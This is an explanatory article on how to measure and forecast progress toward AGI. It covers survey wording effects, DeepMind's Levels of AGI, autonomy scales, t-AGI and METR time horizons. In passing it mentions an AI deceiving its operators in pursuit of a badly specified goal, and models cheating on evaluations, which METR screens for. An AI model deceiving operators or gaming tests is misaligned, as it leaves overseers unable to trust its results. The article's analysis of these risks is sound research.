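# Graded measures of progress toward AGI as an alternative to a single arrival date

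## Why a single AGI date is hard to forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. The public usually hears forecasts of AGI as a single year, such as 2030 or 2047. Graded frameworks instead place AI systems on levels or a continuous scale, and forecasters can use them to predict how far along systems will be at a given time. The argument for these frameworks starts with the weaknesses of single-date forecasts.

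### What a date forecast contains

A forecaster who answers "2034" is usually summarizing a probability distribution over many years. For example, *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The median is 2034, which means AGI is as likely to arrive by then as to arrive later or never. Someone who holds this view would have no reason to be surprised if AGI arrived in 2029 or still hadn't arrived in 2040. Reporting only the median leaves out the eighteen-year gap between the 25% and 75% marks.

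Forecasting a date for AGI requires a definition of AGI, and every definition has to settle which tasks count. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median forecast gave a 50% chance that within 25 years AI could do 90% of the tasks people are paid for, and a 50% chance that within 50 years it could do 99% of them. The kind of task also matters. The AGI question on Metaculus, a forecasting website, includes robotic manipulation, while a definition based on knowledge work excludes physical skill.

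The other choice is whom to compare the system with, which could be average adults, trained professionals or the best living experts. Software might draft a better contract than most adults many years before it drafts a better one than a good lawyer, and either moment could count as "human level". OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outdo humans at the most economically important work, according to NDTV's Hindi-language report *OpenAI के Astra को लेकर मचा है हंगामा!* That definition doesn't specify which humans.

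### Two wordings, two dates

AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that has surveyed machine-learning researchers since 2016, has the best evidence on how much a question's wording changes the forecast date. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the group's 2023 survey, which gathered answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues. AI Impacts worded the question about human-level AI in two ways.

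One form was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was about "full automation of labor", which exists once machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The instructions for both questions were to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore cases such as jury service where being human is an advantage.

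The aggregate forecast gave machines a 50% chance of beating workers at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance of beating them at every occupation by 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, but they should nearly coincide. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat workers at every task ought to beat them at every occupation too.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the questions about tasks and occupations produced different dates, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks began with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. People who got the question about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs may have made them more cautious. Some respondents may have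 thought of physical work only when they read "occupation", or may have estimated when jobs would be automated rather than when they could be, despite the instructions. The survey did not separate these explanations, so nobody can tell which date is closer to what respondents believed.

A smaller change in wording also affected the forecasts. The survey asked half the respondents for the years when the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked the other half for the chance by fixed years. Although the definition was the same, the group asked for years reached 50% after 17 years and the group asked for probabilities after 34. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, giving the two formats equal weight. The widely cited 2047 date is where that average crosses 50%, so it combines two quite different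 answers. There is no evidence on which format is more accurate.

The gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations appeared in the first survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported that survey's forecast of a 50% chance of full automation of labour within 122 years. The gap appears again in the most recent edition, which researchers answered in December 2024 and AI Impacts published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives that edition's main figures.

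| Year of the answers | 50% year, every task | 50% year, every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | about 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Between 2016 and 2024, the forecast for tasks moved 19 years closer. In every edition of the survey, asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the forecast by at least 56 years. The statement "AI researchers now expect AGI by 2042" reflects a real shift in opinion, but the year depends more on which question the survey asked than on anything that happened in AI over that period.

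The 2042 figure rests on 1,580 respondents, and only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied. Staff of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because AI Impacts drew its list from publication venues where those companies now publish less than they used to. The survey also predates the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

Forecasters also give different dates when the wording is identical. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, half of a group of mostly junior AI professionals expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compares two groups of superforecasters (people with excellent records on political and economic questions) who both used the Metaculus definition. In 2022, one group gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. A year later, the other group, Samotsvety,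 gave about a 28% chance by 2030. The first group had little expertise in AI and answered before ChatGPT came out. Samotsvety's members had followed AI closely, so they probably also took fast progress more seriously to begin with. The review concludes that none of the available forecasts looks especially reliable, and that together they neither establish that AGI will arrive soon nor rule it out.

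### A system that is ahead and behind at once

Forecasting a date for AGI assumes that people will recognise it when it arrives. Events in September 2026 put that in doubt. OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and within days Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Both men had a commercial stake in the answer. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither named a definition, a test or a threshold. TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares ‘AGI has arrived’* reports that Huang had made the same announcement before.

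Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, criticized claims that AGI had arrived, saying "Declaring victory without a definition simply muddies the waters" in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' as OpenAI unveils GPT 6* (2026). He and Miles Brundage had earlier proposed ten very different tasks and agreed to treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. By Marcus's count, Astra succeeded at one or two of them.

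The published scores do not clearly support either side. OpenAI reported that its model Astra solved 97.6% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Its score on ARC-AGI-3, where a system must explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions, depended on the software connecting it to the test. AGI Society lists 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, warned that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

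Percentages from different tests are hard to compare, because a low score may only mean that the test was hard. Comparing an AI system with people on the same tasks is more informative. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, given hours or days. This is an example of an uneven profile, often called a jagged profile, in which a system is strong in some areas and weak in others. Human skills vary too, but someone who can solve research problems in mathematics can normally also learn routine office work, which cannot safely be assumed of an AI system.

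Some of the disagreement is about what "general" means. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser explains that breadth and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were clumsy but broad. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, puts breadth first and concludes that AGI arrived with language models some years ago. Joscha Bach, who helped found the field of AGI research, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text and computation than today's models need. On his view, AGI has not arrived yet. No new test score for Astra would settle this, because the two men want to measure different things.

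Researchers disagree about when AGI will arrive even when they are given the same definition. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, defining AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said such a system already exists, 24.3% expected one within two years and 19.4% within three to five. The sample is small and the exact shares mean little, but the researchers clearly disagreed about whether AGI had already arrived.

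### How to score a forecast

Forecasting organisations deal with such disputes by setting rules in advance for resolution, which is the decision on how a question came out. These rules can seem pedantic. In one survey, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies the accuracy of forecasts, asked when the US government would issue a directive restricting the release of an advanced AI system. On 12 June 2026, the government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) counts the forecast event as not yet having happened, because Anthropic had already released both models and so the directive did not restrict their release.

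Once questions resolve, there are two things to check. Calibration is the match between stated chances and outcomes: of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% happen. A proper scoring rule turns each forecast and outcome into a number in such a way that forecasters do best by stating what they believe. The Brier score is the common example. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where 1 stands for "it happened" and 0 for "it did not", and lower is better. For a forecast of 80%:

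- the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- the event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Exaggerating confidence worsens a forecaster's expected score. A forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance and says so can expect an average score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Claiming certainty would give 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, which is worse. Answering 50% to every question always gives a score of 0.25.

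These tools work poorly for an AGI date. Suppose the 2027 mark in the blog post's forecast passes without AGI. Its 25% then scores about 0.06, and a sceptic who had said 5% scores 0.0025. The sceptic's score is slightly better, but this is only one question, and calibration can only be judged over many. The forecast's next dates to check are 2034 and 2045. Nearer and smaller events give quicker feedback. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2022 thought that AI would not write simple Python code until around 2027, but 80,000 Hours judges that AI could definitely do so by 2024. That mistake took two years to come to light, while a mistake about 2047 could go unnoticed for decades.

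### The competing approaches

Researchers who work with levels grade a system's performance and its generality separately. Others measure the length of the tasks an AI system can finish, based on how long those tasks take humans, and then extend the trend. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, among others, forecast what fraction of human work AI could do by a given year. Ability profiles include a separate score for each mental faculty, such as memory or reasoning, which keeps a system's weak spots visible. Defenders of a single date reply that one sharply defined event, with strict rules for resolution, is still the easiest thing to bet on and to check. Some critics reject capability thresholds altogether, dated or graded, because they think the speed at which people and firms adopt AI will matter more than what the systems can do in a test.

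## Levels that combine performance and generality

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), one of the most cited attempts to grade progress toward AGI, rates AI systems on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can handle. The paper comes from Google DeepMind, and its eight authors include Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who helped popularise the term AGI. They released it in 2023, published it at a leading machine-learning conference in 2024 and revised it in September 2025.

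Morris and colleagues modeled the scheme on the six levels engineers use to grade driving automation, which range from a car the driver fully controls to one that needs no driver. Regulators and carmakers can use those levels without first agreeing on when a car becomes "self-driving". The researchers wanted a similar shared vocabulary for AGI.

### Six principles

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine existing definitions of AGI and related ideas, then drew up six principles for a better one:

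1. Judge a system by what it can do. Whether it is conscious, or thinks as people do, is irrelevant.
2. Measure both generality and performance.
3. Require cognitive tasks but not physical ones. The cognitive tasks should include metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.
4. Count what a system could do, even if nobody has deployed it. Legal or social obstacles may keep a capable system out of use.
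5. Test realistic tasks that people value, even if they are harder to score than a standard exam.
6. Describe the path to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

The second principle is a response to the view that breadth is enough for AGI, which Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig set out in 2023. Morris and colleagues agree that breadth is essential, but they think a model that writes code or does mathematics unreliably does not perform well enough to count as AGI.

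People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived can both be partly right if they mean different levels. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition of AGI at Level 1 of their scale, many other definitions at Level 2, and OpenAI's definition, which is based on economically valuable work, at Level 4. Greg Brockman of OpenAI could have meant any of these levels when he said he thought AGI was here, though by his company's definition he would have been claiming Level 4.

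### The matrix

The scheme is a table with six levels of performance and two categories of generality. A narrow system does one clearly defined task or set of tasks. A general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator, compiler | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
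| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none yet |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | none yet |
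| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish (chess) | none yet; this would be artificial superintelligence |

AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Morris and colleagues rate it superhuman because it does this better than the world's top scientists, but the rating applies only to that task.

Level 4 was originally called "Virtuoso", but the 2025 revision renamed it "Exceptional". Some papers still use the old name. The revision kept the September 2023 assessment of general systems, so its "none yet" entries don't show how the models of 2026 would rate.

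### How a system gets its level

Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, not with the whole population, so they would judge its English writing against people who are literate and fluent in English. This can make Level 2 much harder to reach than "50th percentile" suggests. Suppose 2% of adults can prepare a company's accounts. A system that beats half of them is better at that task than 99% of all adults, assuming people without the skill do worse. For a skill that nearly every adult has, such as reading a bus timetable, the 50th percentile is about average among all adults.

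Deciding who has a skill is not always easy, and including first-year students among "people who can program" would lower the standard for coding. Morris and colleagues also apply their own rule loosely. It calls for comparing an image generator with people who can draw, but they rate DALL-E 2, released in 2022, as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw. They add that DALL-E 2 may only be Competent in practice, since most users cannot write the prompts that produce its best results.

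A general system's level is the minimum performance it achieves on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, the leading chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple code but Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and those requiring factual accuracy, so they were Emerging AGI overall. Because a single level hides this unevenness, Morris and colleagues want developers to publish the mixture of levels in each model's documentation. They also think the order in which a system acquires skills could affect safety. For example, a system with strong knowledge of chemical engineering but weak ethical reasoning might be dangerous.

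### Autonomy is a separate scale

Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately from capability, because a highly capable system does not have to act alone. They define each level of autonomy by how people and the system divide the work, and pair it with the risks it introduces.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | AI that would probably make it practical | Example risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | a person does everything | none | existing risks |
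| 1: Tool | a person controls the task and automates small parts | Competent narrow AI | loss of skills |
| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work when asked | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | over-trust, manipulation |
| 3: Collaborator | a person and AI work as equals | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | treating AI as human, rapid social change |
| 4: Expert | AI leads and a person gives guidance | Expert AGI | mass job losses |
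| 5: Agent | AI works fully autonomously | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | misaligned goals, concentration of power |

More capable systems make more autonomy possible, but people may still want less of it. For example, someone learning to drive needs a car that does not drive itself, however good the technology becomes.

A system can also be highly autonomous without being general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses its own autonomy scale, from 0 to 5, and rates a Waymo driverless car at 4, although the car only drives. Forecasts of when AI will act on its own therefore need separate probabilities from forecasts of AGI.

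Presgraves (2026), in *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, objects that Morris and colleagues' autonomy levels describe how people choose to deploy a system and leave out how far it directs itself. This is true, but the omission was deliberate, because Morris and colleagues set out to describe ways for people and AI to work together. Presgraves instead scores self-direction from 0 to 5, once while a system is working on a task and once while it is idle. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, scores 2.29 during tasks and 0.57 between them. Presgraves did all the scoring alone and developed the system that scored highest, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The distinction between working alone on an assigned task and starting work unprompted is still useful, and the levels in the table do not capture it.

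Risk also depends on the AGI level. Below Expert AGI, Morris and colleagues expect most harm to come from people misusing AI, deliberately or by accident. Expert AGI would make fewer mistakes but could displace many workers. Morris and colleagues associate the most extreme risks, such as a system deceiving its operators in pursuit of a badly specified goal, with Exceptional AGI and superintelligence. A government preparing for job losses and one worried about losing control of AI would therefore need forecasts for different levels.

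### What the authors left open

Nobody can use the matrix to give a new general model a definitive rating, because Morris and colleagues did not supply a test. They left three questions unanswered:

- Which tasks should the test include?
- What share of them must a system pass to reach a given level?
- Are any tasks compulsory, such as learning a new skill?

They expect the required share of tasks to be very high but probably below 100%, since people are also inconsistent across tasks and still count as generally intelligent. This fits poorly with their rule about "most" tasks, because "most" could mean 51% in ordinary English. The level assigned to an uneven system can depend heavily on the share chosen. They also write that anyone can show that a system is not AGI at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot, which, read strictly, is closer to requiring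 "all" tasks than "most".

Morris and colleagues think testers should keep adding new tasks to the test, because no fixed list could cover everything a general system might do. They are unsure whether the people in the comparison should have tools, including AI tools. If they are allowed tools, the human standard will rise as the tools improve. Later work at Google DeepMind identifies ten cognitive faculties that general intelligence requires, which could provide a structure for the task list.

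The scheme lacks a test, so it did not settle the argument over GPT-6 Astra. Giving Astra a level would require knowing how skilled adults do on the problems it was tested on, and on many other tasks.

### Forecasting with levels

A forecast based on levels gives each level its own probability distribution over years. The table shows the format with invented numbers. Each entry is the chance that some AI system will have reached the level by the end of that year.

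| Level | 2028 | 2032 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent AGI | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Expert AGI | 20% | 50% | 75% |
| Exceptional AGI | 8% | 25% | 55% |
| Superintelligence | 3% | 12% | 35% |

Each row is an ordinary dated forecast for one threshold, and each column shows how advanced AI might be in a given year. The chance that a level will be the highest reached by that year is its entry minus the entry below it. For 2032, the chance that Competent AGI exists but Expert AGI does not is 75% − 50% = 25%.

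A system at the 90th percentile on most tasks is also above the 50th, so a forecaster's probabilities should never rise as one reads down a column. The rows also show how quickly the forecaster expects progress to continue. Here, Expert AGI reaches even odds four years after Competent AGI. Someone who gave only the 2028 date could expect superintelligence to follow within months or not for fifty years.

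AGI is still difficult to date when progress is divided into levels, because each level needs a threshold as clear as any single definition of AGI. A forecaster who uses four levels needs four such thresholds.

Legg has made a similar forecast with three levels of his own. He distinguished minimal AGI, full AGI and artificial superintelligence in the 2025 Google DeepMind podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*.

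| Legg's level | Meaning | Forecast in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | can do the cognitive things people can typically do | 50% by 2028 |
| Full AGI | covers the whole range of human cognition, including inventing new physics or composing great symphonies | three to six years after minimal AGI, and within a decade |
| Superintelligence | has AGI's generality but is far beyond human ability | expected, with no date |

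Only the first row contains a probability. If minimal AGI arrived in 2028, Legg's estimate of the gap would put full AGI between 2031 and 2034, but he did not say how confident he was in that range. He said that every definition of superintelligence he had tried had significant problems, though the paper he co-wrote defines it as outperforming all humans over a wide range of tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a later Google DeepMind report, treats machine intelligence beyond the human level as a continuum.

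Legg's minimal AGI resembles Competent AGI, but his test for it is stricter about breadth. He would first give the system thousands of tasks on which typical human performance is known, and a single failure would disqualify it. If it passed, a team allowed to examine its inner workings would spend a month or two looking for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system cannot. Finding even one would mean the system failed. Competent AGI allows some failures, so a model could reach that level well before it met Legg's standard.

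Legg says that since 2009 he has given a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with that estimate and thought it premature to declare that AGI had arrived, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

Forecasts by Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of DeepMind, show what a single date leaves out. Marcus's *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026) quotes him saying in January 2026 that AGI must have all human cognitive capabilities, including the creativity of an Einstein or a Picasso, as well as physical skill. He then thought it was five to ten years away. A few months later he said 2030, give or take a year. By October he said 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

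Headlines could report that Hassabis and Legg both predict "AGI by 2028" even if the two men mean different levels of capability. If Hassabis still uses his January definition, he expects something more demanding than full AGI at about the time Legg gives even odds on minimal AGI. Hassabis may instead have relaxed his definition during the year. If he had given a separate date for each level, readers could tell whether he had changed his standard or his view of the technology.

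### More than two degrees of generality

The matrix has five levels of AI performance but only two categories of generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call it a valuable starting point, but argue that generality comes in degrees and that forecasting an AI agent's impact requires knowing how general it is. They propose five degrees, above a zero for systems that can do nothing:

1. one task, such as a single game
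2. a closely related set of tasks, such as board games
3. several areas that need different abilities, such as language, logic and creativity
4. most areas of human cognitive work
5. every human cognitive task

On a graded scale of generality, AlphaGo gets a 1 and the Waymo car a 2, whereas Morris and colleagues' scheme would count both as narrow. The change from the third degree to the fourth probably matters most for forecasts of AGI, and a scheme with only two categories, narrow and general, can't describe a system partway there. Morris and colleagues could add degrees of generality without changing much else, because they define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given performance, and a range can be divided into as many degrees as are useful.

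Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's finer scale for generality is still fairly coarse. They give a 3 to both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later Anthropic model assessed with tools such as a web browser. Claude scores higher on their other three scales, which cover autonomy, effect on its surroundings and the complexity of the goals it can pursue. The generality degrees also require "mastery" or successful operation, but don't specify how well a system must perform compared with people. To include that comparison, a forecaster would need to combine the five degrees with Morris and colleagues' percentiles, which would create 25 combinations to define and test.

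### An audit of the scheme

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined how well different definitions of AGI could settle a public dispute over whether it has arrived. Morris and colleagues' levels scored as follows:

| Criterion | Score |
|---|---|
| Can people turn it into a test whose result they would agree on? | partial |
| Does it require breadth? | high |
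| Is it explicit about autonomy? | high |
| Does it specify the standard of comparison? | partial |
| Will results stay comparable over time? | partial |

Definitions based on psychological tests of human abilities scored high on the first and fourth criteria because they come with established tests and a specified comparison group. The audit also records that Google DeepMind wrote the levels and is still linked to choosing the benchmarks, certifying results and revising the scheme, so a company that builds AI would have a say in whether its own products qualify. Aguilera Briones does not treat this as evidence that the existing ratings are biased.

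The scores are one researcher's judgment, and nobody has independently checked them. The high mark for breadth looks generous, because Aguilera Briones's criterion requires either a set of domains fixed in advance or tests on unfamiliar tasks, and Morris and colleagues have supplied neither. The lower marks match the gaps that Morris and colleagues acknowledge.

Aguilera Briones notes that the criteria would carry different weight for forecasting, which favours definitions tied to measurable trends. The levels currently do poorly by that standard because there is no test for them, and so no series of past results to extend. Forecasters have to rely on judgment about when the next level will come.

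### Levels named after roles

OpenAI has used a different five-level scale internally. According to Presgraves, it measures the most complex tasks an AI can perform and runs from chatbots at Level 1 to organizations at Level 5. The level names describe roles and do not compare AI with a percentile of human workers.

Roles are easier to picture than percentiles. "AI will be able to do the work of an organization by 2032" means more to most people than "AI will reach the 90th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks". But the name of a role doesn't specify how well the system must perform it. The word "chatbot" covers both a system that gives bad legal advice and one that outdoes most lawyers. A role also doesn't specify how general the system must be, since software that could run an online shop might be useless at running a hospital. A forecast about "organizations" can't be checked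 until someone decides which kinds of organization count and how well the AI must run them.

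## Measuring AI by the length of task it can complete

Task length gives forecasters a unit for measuring progress, the time a person needs to do the work, whereas percentiles and job roles give them only categories. A minute's work and a month's work lie on the same scale, so forecasters can track a system's position on it from year to year. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a broad version of this idea, called t-AGI, in 2023. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has measured a narrower version, called the time horizon, since 2025.

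### Ngo's t-AGI

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo (2023) argues that treating AGI as a single threshold makes less sense as AGI gets closer. He calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. The time limit applies only to the experts, so a system that took a day to beat what they produce in an hour on most tasks would still count as a 1-hour AGI.

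| Time t | Examples of what the system must do better than most experts |
|---|---|
| 1 second | answer trivia questions, recognise objects, judge whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | answer questions about a short text or video, look up facts, blur part of a photo |
| 1 hour | sit exams, write short articles, diagnose patients, give legal opinions |
| 1 day | write insightful essays, negotiate business deals, develop new apps, review scientific papers |
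| 1 month | found a startup, supervise a large project, write an operating system, make scientific discoveries |
| 1 year | almost everything |

Ngo stops at a year because he thinks people can nearly always split longer projects, such as proving Fermat's last theorem, into parts that don't require knowledge of the whole. A commenter on his post disagreed, pointing out that it takes more than a year to become a surgeon or to learn higher mathematics from scratch. An AI system that could do every existing job but couldn't learn a new profession would still leave work for people.

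Like Morris and colleagues, Ngo compares AI with people who have the relevant skill. He thinks that comparing it with most people would mean little because they have too little experience of most tasks, and that "better than most humans at chess" is a barely defined standard. He doubts that the exact choice of expert matters. He also leaves out how much computing power the system uses, because he expects that a system that can do a task will almost always need only a negligible share of the world's computers to do it.

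A system can be much better than people at short tasks and worse at long ones. Ngo expects the first system that matches experts over 100 hours to be much better than any human at one-hour tasks. To describe abilities beyond those of any individual, he defines a (t,n)-AGI as a system that outperforms any group of n people working together on a task for time t. He usually thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would outperform all of humanity working together for a year. Nobody could run that comparison, but this definition is more precise than the ones Legg found inadequate.

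### Why longer tasks should be harder

The scale is useful for forecasting only if longer tasks are harder for AI systems. Ngo thinks they are, because long tasks require coherence over time, meaning the ability to keep work on course through many steps. People still struggle with this, even though evolution presumably selected for it strongly. The longer a language model works, the further its situation gets from those it was trained on. Training on long tasks uses more computation, and each attempt takes more real time, so developers can collect fewer examples. Ngo also suspected that the model designs of 2023 were poorly suited to long tasks, but gave this little weight because he expected researchers to fix it.

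The points about training matter less if models can learn mostly from short tasks and need only a little practice on long ones. One commenter on the post expected this, and so expected faster progress than Ngo did.

Another commenter questioned whether tasks should be grouped by length. He had once spent a month or two working out how a new kind of lidar, a laser-based distance sensor, would behave. He thought AI might soon summarise a 10,000-page book, which would also take a person about a month, but that language models would never manage a month of original lidar design without new algorithms. Ngo agreed that AI wouldn't master all one-month tasks at once, but he still expected it to master them closer together than someone who ignored task length would predict. He also thought AI would be able to write a passable summary long before it could match one that an expert took a month to write.

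Ngo called the usefulness of his scale an empirical matter but didn't propose a test for placing a system on it. METR's time horizon has such a test, though it covers a much smaller range of work.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), partly because ordinary benchmarks can't compare models of very different ability. A test that GPT-2 could partly solve in 2019 would have been trivial for o1, OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model, and GPT-2 would have scored zero on any test hard enough for o1. Measuring tasks by human completion time puts both models on the same scale.

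METR describes the procedure on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The procedure starts with a fixed set of tasks, called a task suite, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR took tasks from two existing collections, HCAST and RE-Bench, and added a set of short software tasks. Each task has complete instructions and a result that a program can score.

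A long task has to be one connected piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks rather than one long task, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's typical example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complicated system in which every repair exposes another fault.

METR then finds out how long the tasks take people. It hires professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience, gives them generally the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the task's length is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for errors.

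To test a model, METR connects it to software that lets it use tools and carry out many steps. METR tries this setup on a small, separate group of tasks. The model then makes six independent attempts at each task in the main suite, within a limit on how much text it can process. Staff check suspicious successes for cheating before they calculate the result. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

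### From successes and failures to one number

METR fits a curve to the results. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the method is logistic regression, which here estimates the probability of success from the logarithm of the human completion time. One way to write the curve is:

**p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h₅₀ / t)))**

- p(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t.
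- h₅₀ is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h₅₀, the logarithm is zero and p is one half.
- β is the slope, which shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
- e is the mathematical constant 2.718.

The formula is easier to use in terms of log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). A 50% chance has log-odds of 0 and an 80% chance has log-odds of 1.386. The same curve is then:

**log-odds of success = β × log₂(h₅₀ / t)**

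Every doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount, β. This assumes that going from two minutes to four makes a task harder for AI by as much as going from two hours to four. However, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5, a model Anthropic released in late 2025, shows how the numbers fit together. On METR's original suite it had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. These two points determine the whole curve:

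1. The 50% horizon is 289 minutes, which is 10.7 times the 80% horizon. That is 3.42 doublings, because 2 to the power of 3.42 is 10.7.
2. Over those doublings the log-odds fall from 1.386 to 0, so β is 1.386 / 3.42, or about 0.4. In terms of plain odds, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third.
3. A 16-hour task takes 960 minutes, or 1.73 doublings more than the 50% horizon. The log-odds are −0.4 × 1.73, or about −0.7, which is a 33% chance of success.

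| Human time for the task | Opus 4.5's chance of success on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

Success declines gradually as tasks get longer, so a model can complete some tasks above its horizon and fail some below it. Opus 4.5 could be expected to finish a third of the tasks that take people two working days and to fail more than a quarter of those that take an hour.

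A model can also succeed or fail consistently on particular tasks whose length is close to its 50% horizon. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, when the model had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which of these groups a task belonged to could predict GPT-5's result much better than they could from the horizon alone.

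### Why 50%?

The measured task length depends heavily on the success rate required. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low standard, because unreliability is the main weakness of today's AI and a graph of 50% horizons doesn't address it. An employer who can't easily check the work would care far more about Opus 4.5's 27-minute horizon at a higher success rate than about its horizon of nearly five hours at 50%.

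The choice between the 50% and 80% success thresholds can also change how impressive a new model looks. Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon was about the same as those of older models because its gains were mainly on longer tasks. METR finds that the two horizons have grown at very similar rates, so the choice matters less for the long-run trend than for comparing two releases.

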